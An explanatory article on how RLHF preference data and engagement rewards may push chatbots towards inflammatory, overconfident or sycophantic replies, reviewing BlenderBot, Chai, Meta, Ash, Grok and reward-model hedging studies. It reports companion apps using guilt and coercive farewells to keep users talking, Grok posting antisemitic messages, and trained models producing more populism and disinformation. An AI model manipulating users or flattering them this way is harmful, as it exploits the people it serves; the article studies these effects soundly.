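# Engagement signals, preference data and whether reward models favour inflammatory or assertive replies over calming ones

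## How people's reactions become a chatbot's reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of their replies. A developer collects records of which replies people liked, trains a second model to predict that liking as a number, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher numbers. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Its weakness is that whatever people favour when they react, including things they would not defend on reflection, can become part of how the chatbot replies.

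People bring chatbots their quarrels with relatives, colleagues and political opponents. A reply can inflame the quarrel, judge it with great confidence, take the user's side or help to settle it. Training can encourage any of these, depending on which reactions the developer collects and what it does with them.

### From judgements to a score

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and use people's reactions in the next stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the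 replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so contractors can produce many comparisons from a modest amount of reading. These records of which of two replies a person judged better are called preference data.

The reward model comes next. It is usually a language model too, except that its last layer puts out a single number for a whole reply instead of a prediction of the next word. To connect those numbers with people's choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in two steps. Give each reply a hidden strength p, and let the chance that a judge picks reply a over reply b be a's share of their combined strength, p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Then write each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any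 number, positive or negative. The share becomes

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

Suppose raters prefer a to b in 55 cases out of 100. The odds are 55/45, or 1.22, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.20. A preference of 75 to 25 corresponds to a gap of 1.10, and one of 90 to 10 to a gap of 2.20. Gaps add up, so if a leads b by 0.20 and b leads c by 0.20, the formula predicts that a will beat c about 60 percent of the time. But Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that real preferences drift, depend on framing and can even run in a circle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, which no set of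 scores can reproduce.

Fitting the reward model means minimising the total penalty across all comparisons, where the penalty for each is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With a gap of 0.20, the penalty is 0.60 when the rater picks the higher-scoring reply and 0.80 when the rater picks the other. If 100 comparisons of the same two replies split 55 to 45, the total penalty is lowest when the gap is 0.20, as in the worked example. In practice hardly any pair of replies gets 100 judgements, so the reward model has to generalise from features that recur across thousands of pairs. If blunt wording wins 55 percent of the time, other things being equal, the model adds roughly 0.20 to the score of any bluntly worded reply.

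The score does not show why a reply won. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things combined in that one number, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen. Some developers therefore collect several judgements per reply. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters about individual rules as well as which reply was best.

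### Steering towards high scores

Researchers call the chatbot being trained the policy. The simplest way to steer its replies without changing the policy itself is best-of-n sampling. The policy drafts n candidate replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) drew 20 candidates for each turn. The top candidate is sent whether it leads by 0.20 or 2.20, which is one way a slight bias in the labels can become a larger one in what users read.

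Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's internal settings so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, and subtracted a charge for drifting away from the model they had started with. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity to maximise is in essence

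r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to the reply, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the size of the charge. The charge is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough can find strange replies with undeserved high scores.

A developer can also generate many replies and fine-tune the policy on the top scorers, or skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Skipping the reward model does not remove a skew in the data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that such direct methods capture equivalent preference relationships.

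Commercial systems also tend to use more than one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted set of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The effect of any one kind of feedback therefore depends on its weight, which outsiders can rarely see.

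### What counts as a reaction

The classic source of preference data is paid contractors, who read two or more replies to someone else's prompt and pick or rank them. Some forms also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that doesn't allow ties. Reward-model training then usually keeps the winner and discards how much better it was. The label "chosen" also means only that a reply was judged better than the alternative shown, so when both replies inflame a quarrel, one of them still enters the data as the good example.

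The contractor is an outsider too, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who did not write a prompt may misread what its writer wanted. But being an outsider can also help. Lambert passes on a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether people who write prompts should judge the replies at all, given the temptation to reward replies that agree with them.

A rating scores a single reply, say from one to five. Unlike a comparison, it gives a rough idea of how good the reply seemed, but one person's four may be another person's three, and the number doesn't show what a better reply would look like. Chai, a company whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, asks its users to give one to four stars to 5 percent of replies. If a user ignores the request, the reply gets no rating. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement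 with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) turn the stars into yes-or-no labels using a cut-off.

Users give explicit reactions when they leave a thumb, a heart or an upvote, or choose between two replies shown side by side. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model trained on hearts at Meta. Because users leave hearts on single replies rather than choosing between pairs, the model estimates the probability that a given reply will receive one. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the rest count as zeros, whether the user disliked the reply or liked it and moved on. Hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to say goodbye. Refusals seldom get a heart, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues call this feedback implicit,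 although a user who leaves a heart is deliberately judging the reply, unlike one who merely keeps typing.

User behaviour is the easiest source to collect and the hardest to interpret. Pang and colleagues, who worked with logs from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot, use signals such as whether the user sent another message and whether that message reached a set length, such as 20 words. Other signals depend on the message's mood, such as whether a classifier detects joy in it. Irvine and colleagues treat the last few replies before a user leaves as failures and all earlier replies as successes, and they count how often users press the button for a new answer. They say companies care most about retention, the share of users who are active again on, for example, the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Measuring this requires keeping the same people on the same chatbot for a month, so training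 uses shorter-term signals as a substitute.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a user's motive. Pang and colleagues concede that a long message may be a tirade against the chatbot. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user whose next message complains that they had asked for only yes or no. A system that merely counts messages would score this as a success. *WildReward* (2026) goes further by using the content of follow-up messages to sort them into five levels of satisfaction, with a correction for users who react badly to a proper refusal. It still treats a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval.

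Silence is ambiguous as well. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model the logged reaction as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on it, for example by copying it. Y is 0 in three of the four combinations, so a 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply, was not disposed to act, or both. The disposition to act also varies with the subject, since people copy useful factual answers into their notes but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much it helped.

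### Four properties of a reply

Hearts, stars and message counts apply to any subject, but the dispute over conflict concerns four properties of replies that people tend to conflate when they call chatbots "toxic" or "supportive". An inflammatory reply provokes or attacks the user or a third party and tends to raise hostility. An assertive reply is confident and has few hedges, whatever its tone or accuracy. An affirming reply endorses the user's actions, claims or side in a dispute. A de-escalating reply lowers hostility or makes the people involved more likely to repair their relationship.

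In an invented example, a woman learns in confidence that her sister went into debt to pay for her own wedding, and she tells their parents. The sister then bars her from the wedding. The woman describes this to a chatbot and asks it to tell her that she is right.

| Possible reply | Inflammatory | Assertive | Affirming | De-escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, and she's a spoiled brat. Tell the whole family what she owes and let her explain herself." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
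| "I could be wrong, but maybe she's just had enough of you. Isn't this what you always do?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "That sounds so painful. You were probably only worried about her. Maybe keep your distance until she's ready to apologise." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "No. She trusted you and you told. Ring her tonight, say you're sorry, and don't bring up the invitation." | No | Yes | No | Yes |

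The reply that begins "That sounds so painful" is the gentlest of the four, but it prolongs the quarrel by encouraging the woman to wait for an apology from her sister, who believes the woman should be the one to apologise. The reply that begins with a flat "No" is firm and unwelcome, but it has the best chance of getting the two of them talking. It could still fail, because the woman may take offence or her sister may not pick up the phone. Whether a reply de-escalates a quarrel depends on what happens between the people afterwards, so anyone who labels it from its text alone has to guess.

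Affirming a user is sometimes correct. If the sister had barred the woman for bringing a girlfriend, a chatbot would be right to tell the woman she had done nothing wrong. The narrower term, sycophancy, means affirming a user when the case calls for correction or disagreement. Published measures also match inflammatory replies only roughly. Pang and colleagues count a reply as "unfriendly" if it is confrontational towards the other speaker, so the "spoiled brat" reply would probably not count, because its target is absent. They count a reply as "controversial" if it contains anything controversial, which includes much legitimate discussion.

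The different kinds of feedback could easily rank these replies differently. A contractor with instructions about harmful text would probably mark down both attacks. The woman might leave a heart under the gentle reply. The taunt that she always does this could provoke a furious paragraph, which would raise the taunt's score if the signal were the length of her response. If the blunt advice worked, she would close the app to ring her sister, and a signal based on further messages would count that as a failure.

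Researchers disagree about how often real training data behave in any of these ways, and they lean towards four views. One is that rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking ends up rewarding it for provoking them, because angry people answer back. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) represents a second view, that raters mistake a confident manner for quality. A third is that users reward chatbots for telling them they are right, which teaches the chatbots to take their side even when they are at fault. The fourth view, which opposes the other three, is that ordinary preference data mostly push reward models away from hostility, because raters dislike it and are usually instructed to mark it down.

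## The view that rewarding engagement rewards provocation

If a developer counts a reply as good whenever the user writes back, a user who answers out of interest and one who answers because the chatbot insulted them produce the same label. A reward model trained on such labels estimates how likely a reply is to draw another message, whatever the reason. It can therefore favour rude replies even if nobody at the company wants a rude chatbot and no user likes one.

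Suppose, using invented numbers, that a courteous reply keeps 60 out of 100 users talking, all because they are interested. A ruder reply interests only 40 but provokes another 30 into answering back, so 70 continue. A reward model that has learned these rates scores the ruder reply at 0.70 and the courteous one at 0.60, so best-of-n sampling picks the ruder one over the courteous one whenever both are candidates. If the ruder reply had provoked only 15 people into answering and the rest had closed the app, it would have scored 0.55 and the reward model would have favoured the courteous reply. The view therefore assumes that provocation keeps more people talking than it drives away. It also depends on how long the developer tracks users, because someone who answers an insult tonight may not open the app tomorrow.

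Part of the view's appeal comes from social media, where an audit found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts about political opponents. Chatbot companies have similar commercial reasons to care about engagement. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025), a paper on planning a conversation several turns ahead, uses the total length of the user's messages as a reward. Its reasons are commercial, since length roughly measures engagement and many providers charge by the amount of text. The same experiments use a separate reward for harmful content, so the length reward does not penalise it.

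### Do provoked people answer or leave?

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye to a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. They first had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the responses used guilt, teasing hints or a description of grabbing the user by the arm to keep the user from leaving. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this in 200 farewells.

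They then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, sent a farewell and received one of six responses. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. After a kind goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages, totalling 2.5 words. After a reply in which Jessie grabbed them by the arm and told them they were not going, they sent an average of 1.59 messages, totalling 16 words. A reward that counted messages would score the arm-grab reply about seven times as high as the kind goodbye.

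Participants also rated how they had felt when the response arrived, and De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much of the extra chatting each emotion explained. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words under all five manipulative responses, while enjoyment explained none of them. Anger did not explain the extra time people stayed, which suggests that angry participants sent quick retorts, such as one participant's reply of "weirdo..." to the arm-grab. Participants gave the ratings after the conversation had ended, so the ratings are weaker evidence about causes than the message counts, which were compared across randomly assigned groups.

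This is good evidence that people still reply when they are angry, but the most effective response in the same experiment was a teaser in which Jessie wanted to say "one more thing" before the user went. It drew 3.60 messages, mostly from curiosity. Politeness mattered too. Among people who answered the arm-grab, 43.5 percent did so politely and 32.6 percent reacted negatively. A reward for further messages would probably teach a companion app to hint at secrets before it taught the app to provoke users. In a later experiment, the manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it, and the coercive and needy ones had the strongest effect. A company that rewarded return visits might therefore penalise replies that a message count favours.

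None of this involved training a reward model. The researchers copied the farewells from existing apps, and it is unknown whether those apps produced them because of an engagement reward, their instructions or romantic fiction in their training data.

### The BlenderBot experiment

Pang and colleagues ran the first direct test of which replies an engagement signal favours. They used 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot sent between August 2022 and January 2023, along with what users wrote next. For each signal, such as the user sending any further message, a long one or a joyful one, they trained a separate classifier to estimate whether a reply would draw that response. Each classifier then picked the best of 20 candidate replies from an unchanged BlenderBot.

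The researchers used GPT-3.5 to check 200 replies from each version for several properties, and its answers matched their own more than 90 percent of the time. Crowdworkers compared each version's replies with those of ordinary BlenderBot. The last column of the table shows each version's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the selected reply maximises | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information | Lead with crowdworkers |
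|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% | – |
| Probability of the text itself | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% | +3.0 |
| Chance that the user replies | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1.0 |
| Chance of a reply of 20 or more words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% | +12.0 |
| Chance of a reply of 5 or more words | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% | +5.0 |
| Chance of a joyful reply of 5 or more words | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | +9.5 |

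The version that maximised the chance of a reply was controversial almost three times as often as the one that maximised joy, and unfriendly about twice as often. Both used the same logs, chatbot and number of candidates, so the difference comes from the label. Pang and colleagues suggest that the "user replies" classifier favoured messages that provoke people into responding again. This is plausible, but they never sent the selected replies to users, so they could not check whether people answered the hostile ones.

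The row for the probability of the text is a useful control. In that version BlenderBot also drafted 20 candidates, but selected the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Controversy and unfriendliness fell slightly, so picking from a batch does not raise them by itself. Questions and other requests for information became more common in every version, including this one, so the engagement signals explain little of that increase.

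Crowdworkers did not prefer the "user replies" version, which won 32 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 35. They did prefer the "20 or more words" version, by 12 points, even though 12.5 percent of its replies were unfriendly and the crowdworkers' instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly". This is possible because the rest of its replies could have been better in other ways. When Pang and colleagues left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, its lead grew to 15.9 points. The bad replies therefore seem to have been a side effect of the signal, not the reason people preferred this version. But a developer who looked only at the overall preference would have adopted it without noticing the bad replies.

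How far can 200 replies per version support all this? The rise in controversial replies from 17.0 to 24.5 percent is a rise from 34 replies to 49. For two independent samples of size n with proportions p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ),

which here comes to 4.0 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the rise of 7.5 points has an interval of roughly −0.4 to 15.4. It just includes zero. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, is shakier still, with an interval of about −2.6 to 9.6.

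The comparison between signals is firmer. The gap in controversy between the "user replies" and "joyful reply" versions is 16.0 points, with an interval of 8.9 to 23.1, and the fall from ordinary BlenderBot to the joyful version has an interval of about 2.0 to 15.0. If the versions answered the same conversations, as seems likely, a paired analysis might narrow these ranges. However, the researchers tested several signals against several properties, and a few large differences will occur by chance among that many comparisons. In the crowdworker tests, only the versions that did well in a first hundred comparisons got a second hundred, so the score of −1.0 has a margin of about 16 points either way, and the winners' leads may be slightly overstated.

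It is fair to conclude that the choice of signal changes how much controversy a chatbot produces, and that rewarding joy reduces it. Rewarding replies probably makes a chatbot more hostile than it was before, but these figures don't prove it. The evidence is also weaker for unfriendliness, which is closer to an inflammatory reply than controversy is.

The rate of 24.5 percent implies a fairly weak preference for controversy, because a classifier that ranked controversy above all else could have selected a controversial candidate from nearly every batch of 20. The researchers also tried to train a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would express anger or disgust, but gave up when it reached only about 55 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reward model can hardly favour replies for provoking anger if it cannot predict which ones will, though larger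 models might predict this better than a small classifier from 2023.

### Engagement rewards in live products

Chai tested a reward of this kind on users of its app, including paying customers. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. At each turn, a much smaller reward model picked the best of four candidate replies. In live tests against the same chatbot without a reward model, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

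In a 30-day experiment they compared three labels for a good reply:

| Label for a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations most and brought the fewest people back. This would be expected if some of the extra conversation was unwelcome, for example because people were responding to insults, pointless questions or cliffhangers. The stated uncertainty on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the ranking of the first two labels is probably real, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

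Irvine and colleagues did not measure hostility, so their results cannot show whether the chatbot became more provocative. But retention rose under the continuation reward, and it seems unlikely that more people would come back a month later to a chatbot that had become generally obnoxious. However, Chai's users talk to fictional characters, and some of them may like talking to villains.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment that used engagement signals more cautiously, covering 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Among other signals, the team trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and ended up using only two, continuation and thumbs-up, to help choose examples for fine-tuning.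 The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests, and the best result was a 19.4 percent rise in how much active users engaged. The main response metrics listed in the paper include positive sentiment and preachiness but not hostility, so these results, like Chai's, do not establish whether rewarding engagement rewards provocation. They do show that a company can pursue engagement without using whether the user writes back as its main reward.

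Other engagement signals can push a chatbot in different directions. When Han and colleagues rewarded replies for attracting hearts, a common parting gesture, the model learned to say goodbye. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily optimised version. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished, a habit that a reward for further messages would have penalised.

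The newest test directly concerns message length. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 measures of what users would do next, and could then reward any mixture of them. To test each mixture, they had a second model, trained to imitate Ash's users, continue 1,500 real conversation openings. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest predicted value.

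Rewarding only the length of the user's messages made them about three words longer on average. The share that expressed distress rose by 2.4 percentage points and the share that expressed negative feelings by 2.6. Complaints about the chatbot and disagreement with it fell slightly. The simulated users wrote more because they were going over their troubles, which Zhu and colleagues call rumination. Predicted retention fell by 1.1 points.

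This supports half of the view. A length reward favoured conversations that left people feeling worse, as its critics would predict, but those conversations involved misery rather than quarrels. The result may differ from BlenderBot's because people who open a mental-health app have plenty to write about without being provoked. It also depends on simulated users and on AI judges that labelled their messages. Zhu and colleagues chose not to try the length reward on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so a live test on this app is unlikely.

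### Winning over an audience

A looser version of the argument is that if hostility wins votes and attention among people, a model trained to win votes and attention may learn hostility. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each text, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

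El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before producing it, and the losing version is discarded. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting the audience's written thoughts. The idea is that a comment can show which part of a text worked, whereas a vote applies to the whole text. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the trained models' texts for problems.

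| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Populist campaign statements: before training | 26.69% | 23.02% |
| – after rejection fine-tuning | 30.01% | 24.45% |
| – after text feedback | 29.87% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts: before training | 1.66% | 7.78% |
| – after rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% | 6.64% |
| – after text feedback | 4.79% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric is the measure closest to an inflammatory reply, because it sets "the people" against an enemy. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model's version included a warning about the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Populism rose modestly in all four runs, by between 1.4 and 3.3 points. If each figure is based on one statement for each of the 1,024 candidates set aside for evaluation, the 95 percent margin of error on a difference is nearly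 four points, larger than any single increase. The consistent direction is some further evidence of a real increase, although the two runs for each model share a starting point and so are not independent.

The effects on disinformation are larger and less consistent. With text feedback, the rate in Qwen's posts almost tripled, which is the source of the much-quoted increase of 188.6 percent. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though Llama also became more popular with the simulated audience. Disinformation also differs from provocation. In one of El and Zou's examples, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is false but no more inflammatory than the true figure.

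These texts are speeches and posts written for an audience that does not have to reply. The training signal is a choice between two texts, which is more like a contractor's comparison than a count of the further messages a user sends. The experiment therefore offers evidence on whether popularity favours divisive language, but little on whether a chatbot learns to provoke the person it is talking to. In the human check, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou did not ask people to judge the campaign statements or posts.

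Observational evidence on posts is mixed as well. On Chirper, a social network whose members are all AI accounts, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that accounts that had posted something toxic drew somewhat more engagement than those that had not. But 80 percent of those accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20 percent got far more on their toxic ones. Among people, *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) found that emotional and moral appeals in climate videos drew more likes than logical ones, though an emotional appeal can be an appeal to sympathy rather than a provocation. If hostility increases engagement only for some speakers, a reward averaged over everyone may encourage it little, while a reward tuned to a particular character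 or audience could encourage it a great deal.

### Grok and the instruction to be engaging

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI's explanation mentions engagement but concerns an instruction, not a reward, though people sometimes cite the episode as proof that chasing engagement produces extremism.

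According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on 7 July restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Such instructions are text that the operator places before a conversation, and they affect replies immediately without changing the model. xAI removed lines and compared the results to find which were responsible. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three it blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI said that these lines led Grok in some cases to set aside its core values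 to make a response engaging to the user.

The episode shows that a model can become inflammatory when its instructions tell it to be engaging, permit it to offend, and tell it to match the tone of hostile posts. xAI's account doesn't separate the effect of "keep it engaging" from that of the other two lines, and permission to offend is the more obvious candidate. xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, according to the technology site Wccftech. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by the newsletter Maginative that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the general model on which Grok is built. Neither explanation points to a reward for keeping users talking.

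The distinction affects how to prevent a repeat. xAI could delete the instructions and publish the new ones. But a tendency learned from an engagement reward is in the model's parameters or in the reward model that picks its replies, so there is no instruction to delete, and developers would have to change the labels and train again to remove it.

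## The view that raters reward confidence

A developer who ignores engagement and relies only on paid raters can still train a chatbot to sound too certain. A rater can tell within a sentence or two whether a reply sounds confident, but checking whether it is correct may take ten minutes of searching, and there are usually more replies to compare. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions in which annotators may fall back on superficial features. On this view, raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, so the main bias in preference data is towards certainty rather than hostility.

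DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the strongest philosophical version of this view. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and DeVilling argues that RLHF builds this indifference into chatbots by rewarding an impression of reliability. His claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong, because raters do mark down some of the errors they notice. The empirical question is how many errors they notice and whether tone affects that.

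### The founding study

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers had several chatbots summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone by placing an instruction, hidden from the raters, before each request. One told the chatbot to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it were very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language.

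Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 replies. One rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each reply contained particular kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex each reply was. Nobody asked the quality raters to consider tone. Telling a chatbot to sound confident might change how many mistakes it actually makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

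Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive replies than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims. This mismatch is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that a cautious tone made replies seem less accurate even when they were more accurate.

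A separate experiment in the same paper estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A chatbot trained on such scores would therefore do better by guessing than by declining to answer.

The study's correlation could arise because good replies tend to sound confident, and Hosking and colleagues say that they cannot settle which causes which. The cautious instruction also changed more than the tone, raising refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. The researchers left refusals out when they compared error rates, but some of the remaining replies were worse in substance, which gave raters a reason other than modesty to mark them down. One chatbot, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead.

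The third limit concerns training. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in maker, size and data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so Hosking and colleagues reasonably call this evidence preliminary.

### How an overall impression leaks into separate scores

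Hosking and colleagues found a problem with the obvious response of asking raters about accuracy separately. The problem appeared when they showed raters some pairs in which one reply came from the same chatbot but answered a different request, as if someone had asked for a summary of an article about rail fares and received one about whales.

A reply that doesn't match its request deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't affect whether the reply contains false statements or contradicts itself. The instructions also told raters to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. The raters correctly marked the mismatched replies down for relevance and not for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, with no good reason. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they gave the mismatched reply the lower overall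 score more than 97 percent of the time.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of a reply, which then affects their answers to each question. Some raters may also have misunderstood, since a description of a kettle looks false as a reply to a request about a lamp. Whatever the cause, asking about accuracy separately does not ensure that raters judge it separately, and a confident tone could raise the accuracy score in the same way. The researchers suggest more precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of raters, which would reduce this effect but probably not eliminate it.

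### Scoring the same answer with and without a hedge

To isolate the effect of confidence, later experiments keep the answer fixed and change only how sure it sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements (such as "It's Lima") an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones ("It's definitely Lima") 0.82 and hedged ones ("I think it's Lima") −1.86. Human choices in preference datasets were similarly biased against hedges, but not in favour of emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different numerical confidence scores to identical replies. Reward models consistently favoured the higher number, even on replies that human raters had rejected.

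The most thorough recent test is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They had five reward models score correct and wrong answers to questions, with each answer given either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

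| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer: school maths | The same: exam questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
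| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, but on school maths it favoured a wrong answer stated directly over a hedged right one in nearly three quarters of cases. The average loss across models was 22.6 points. The loss was smallest for DeBERTa, an older model that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones in the first place.

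The reward models marked down hedges even when they could not identify the right answer, which removes one possible justification for the penalty. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of a correct answer 99.7 percent of the time when it could rank the answers correctly, and 98.6 percent of the time when it could not.

These are factual questions, and the bias may be weaker where opinions differ. In *EValueSteer*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two Skywork reward models and four general chatbots on confident and unconfident versions of replies about values, such as the importance of family. In their results, they single out GPT-4.1 Mini for favouring confidence, but in their discussion they describe five of the six models as leaning towards verbose and confident replies. This is at most weak evidence of a general preference for certainty on questions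 that divide people.

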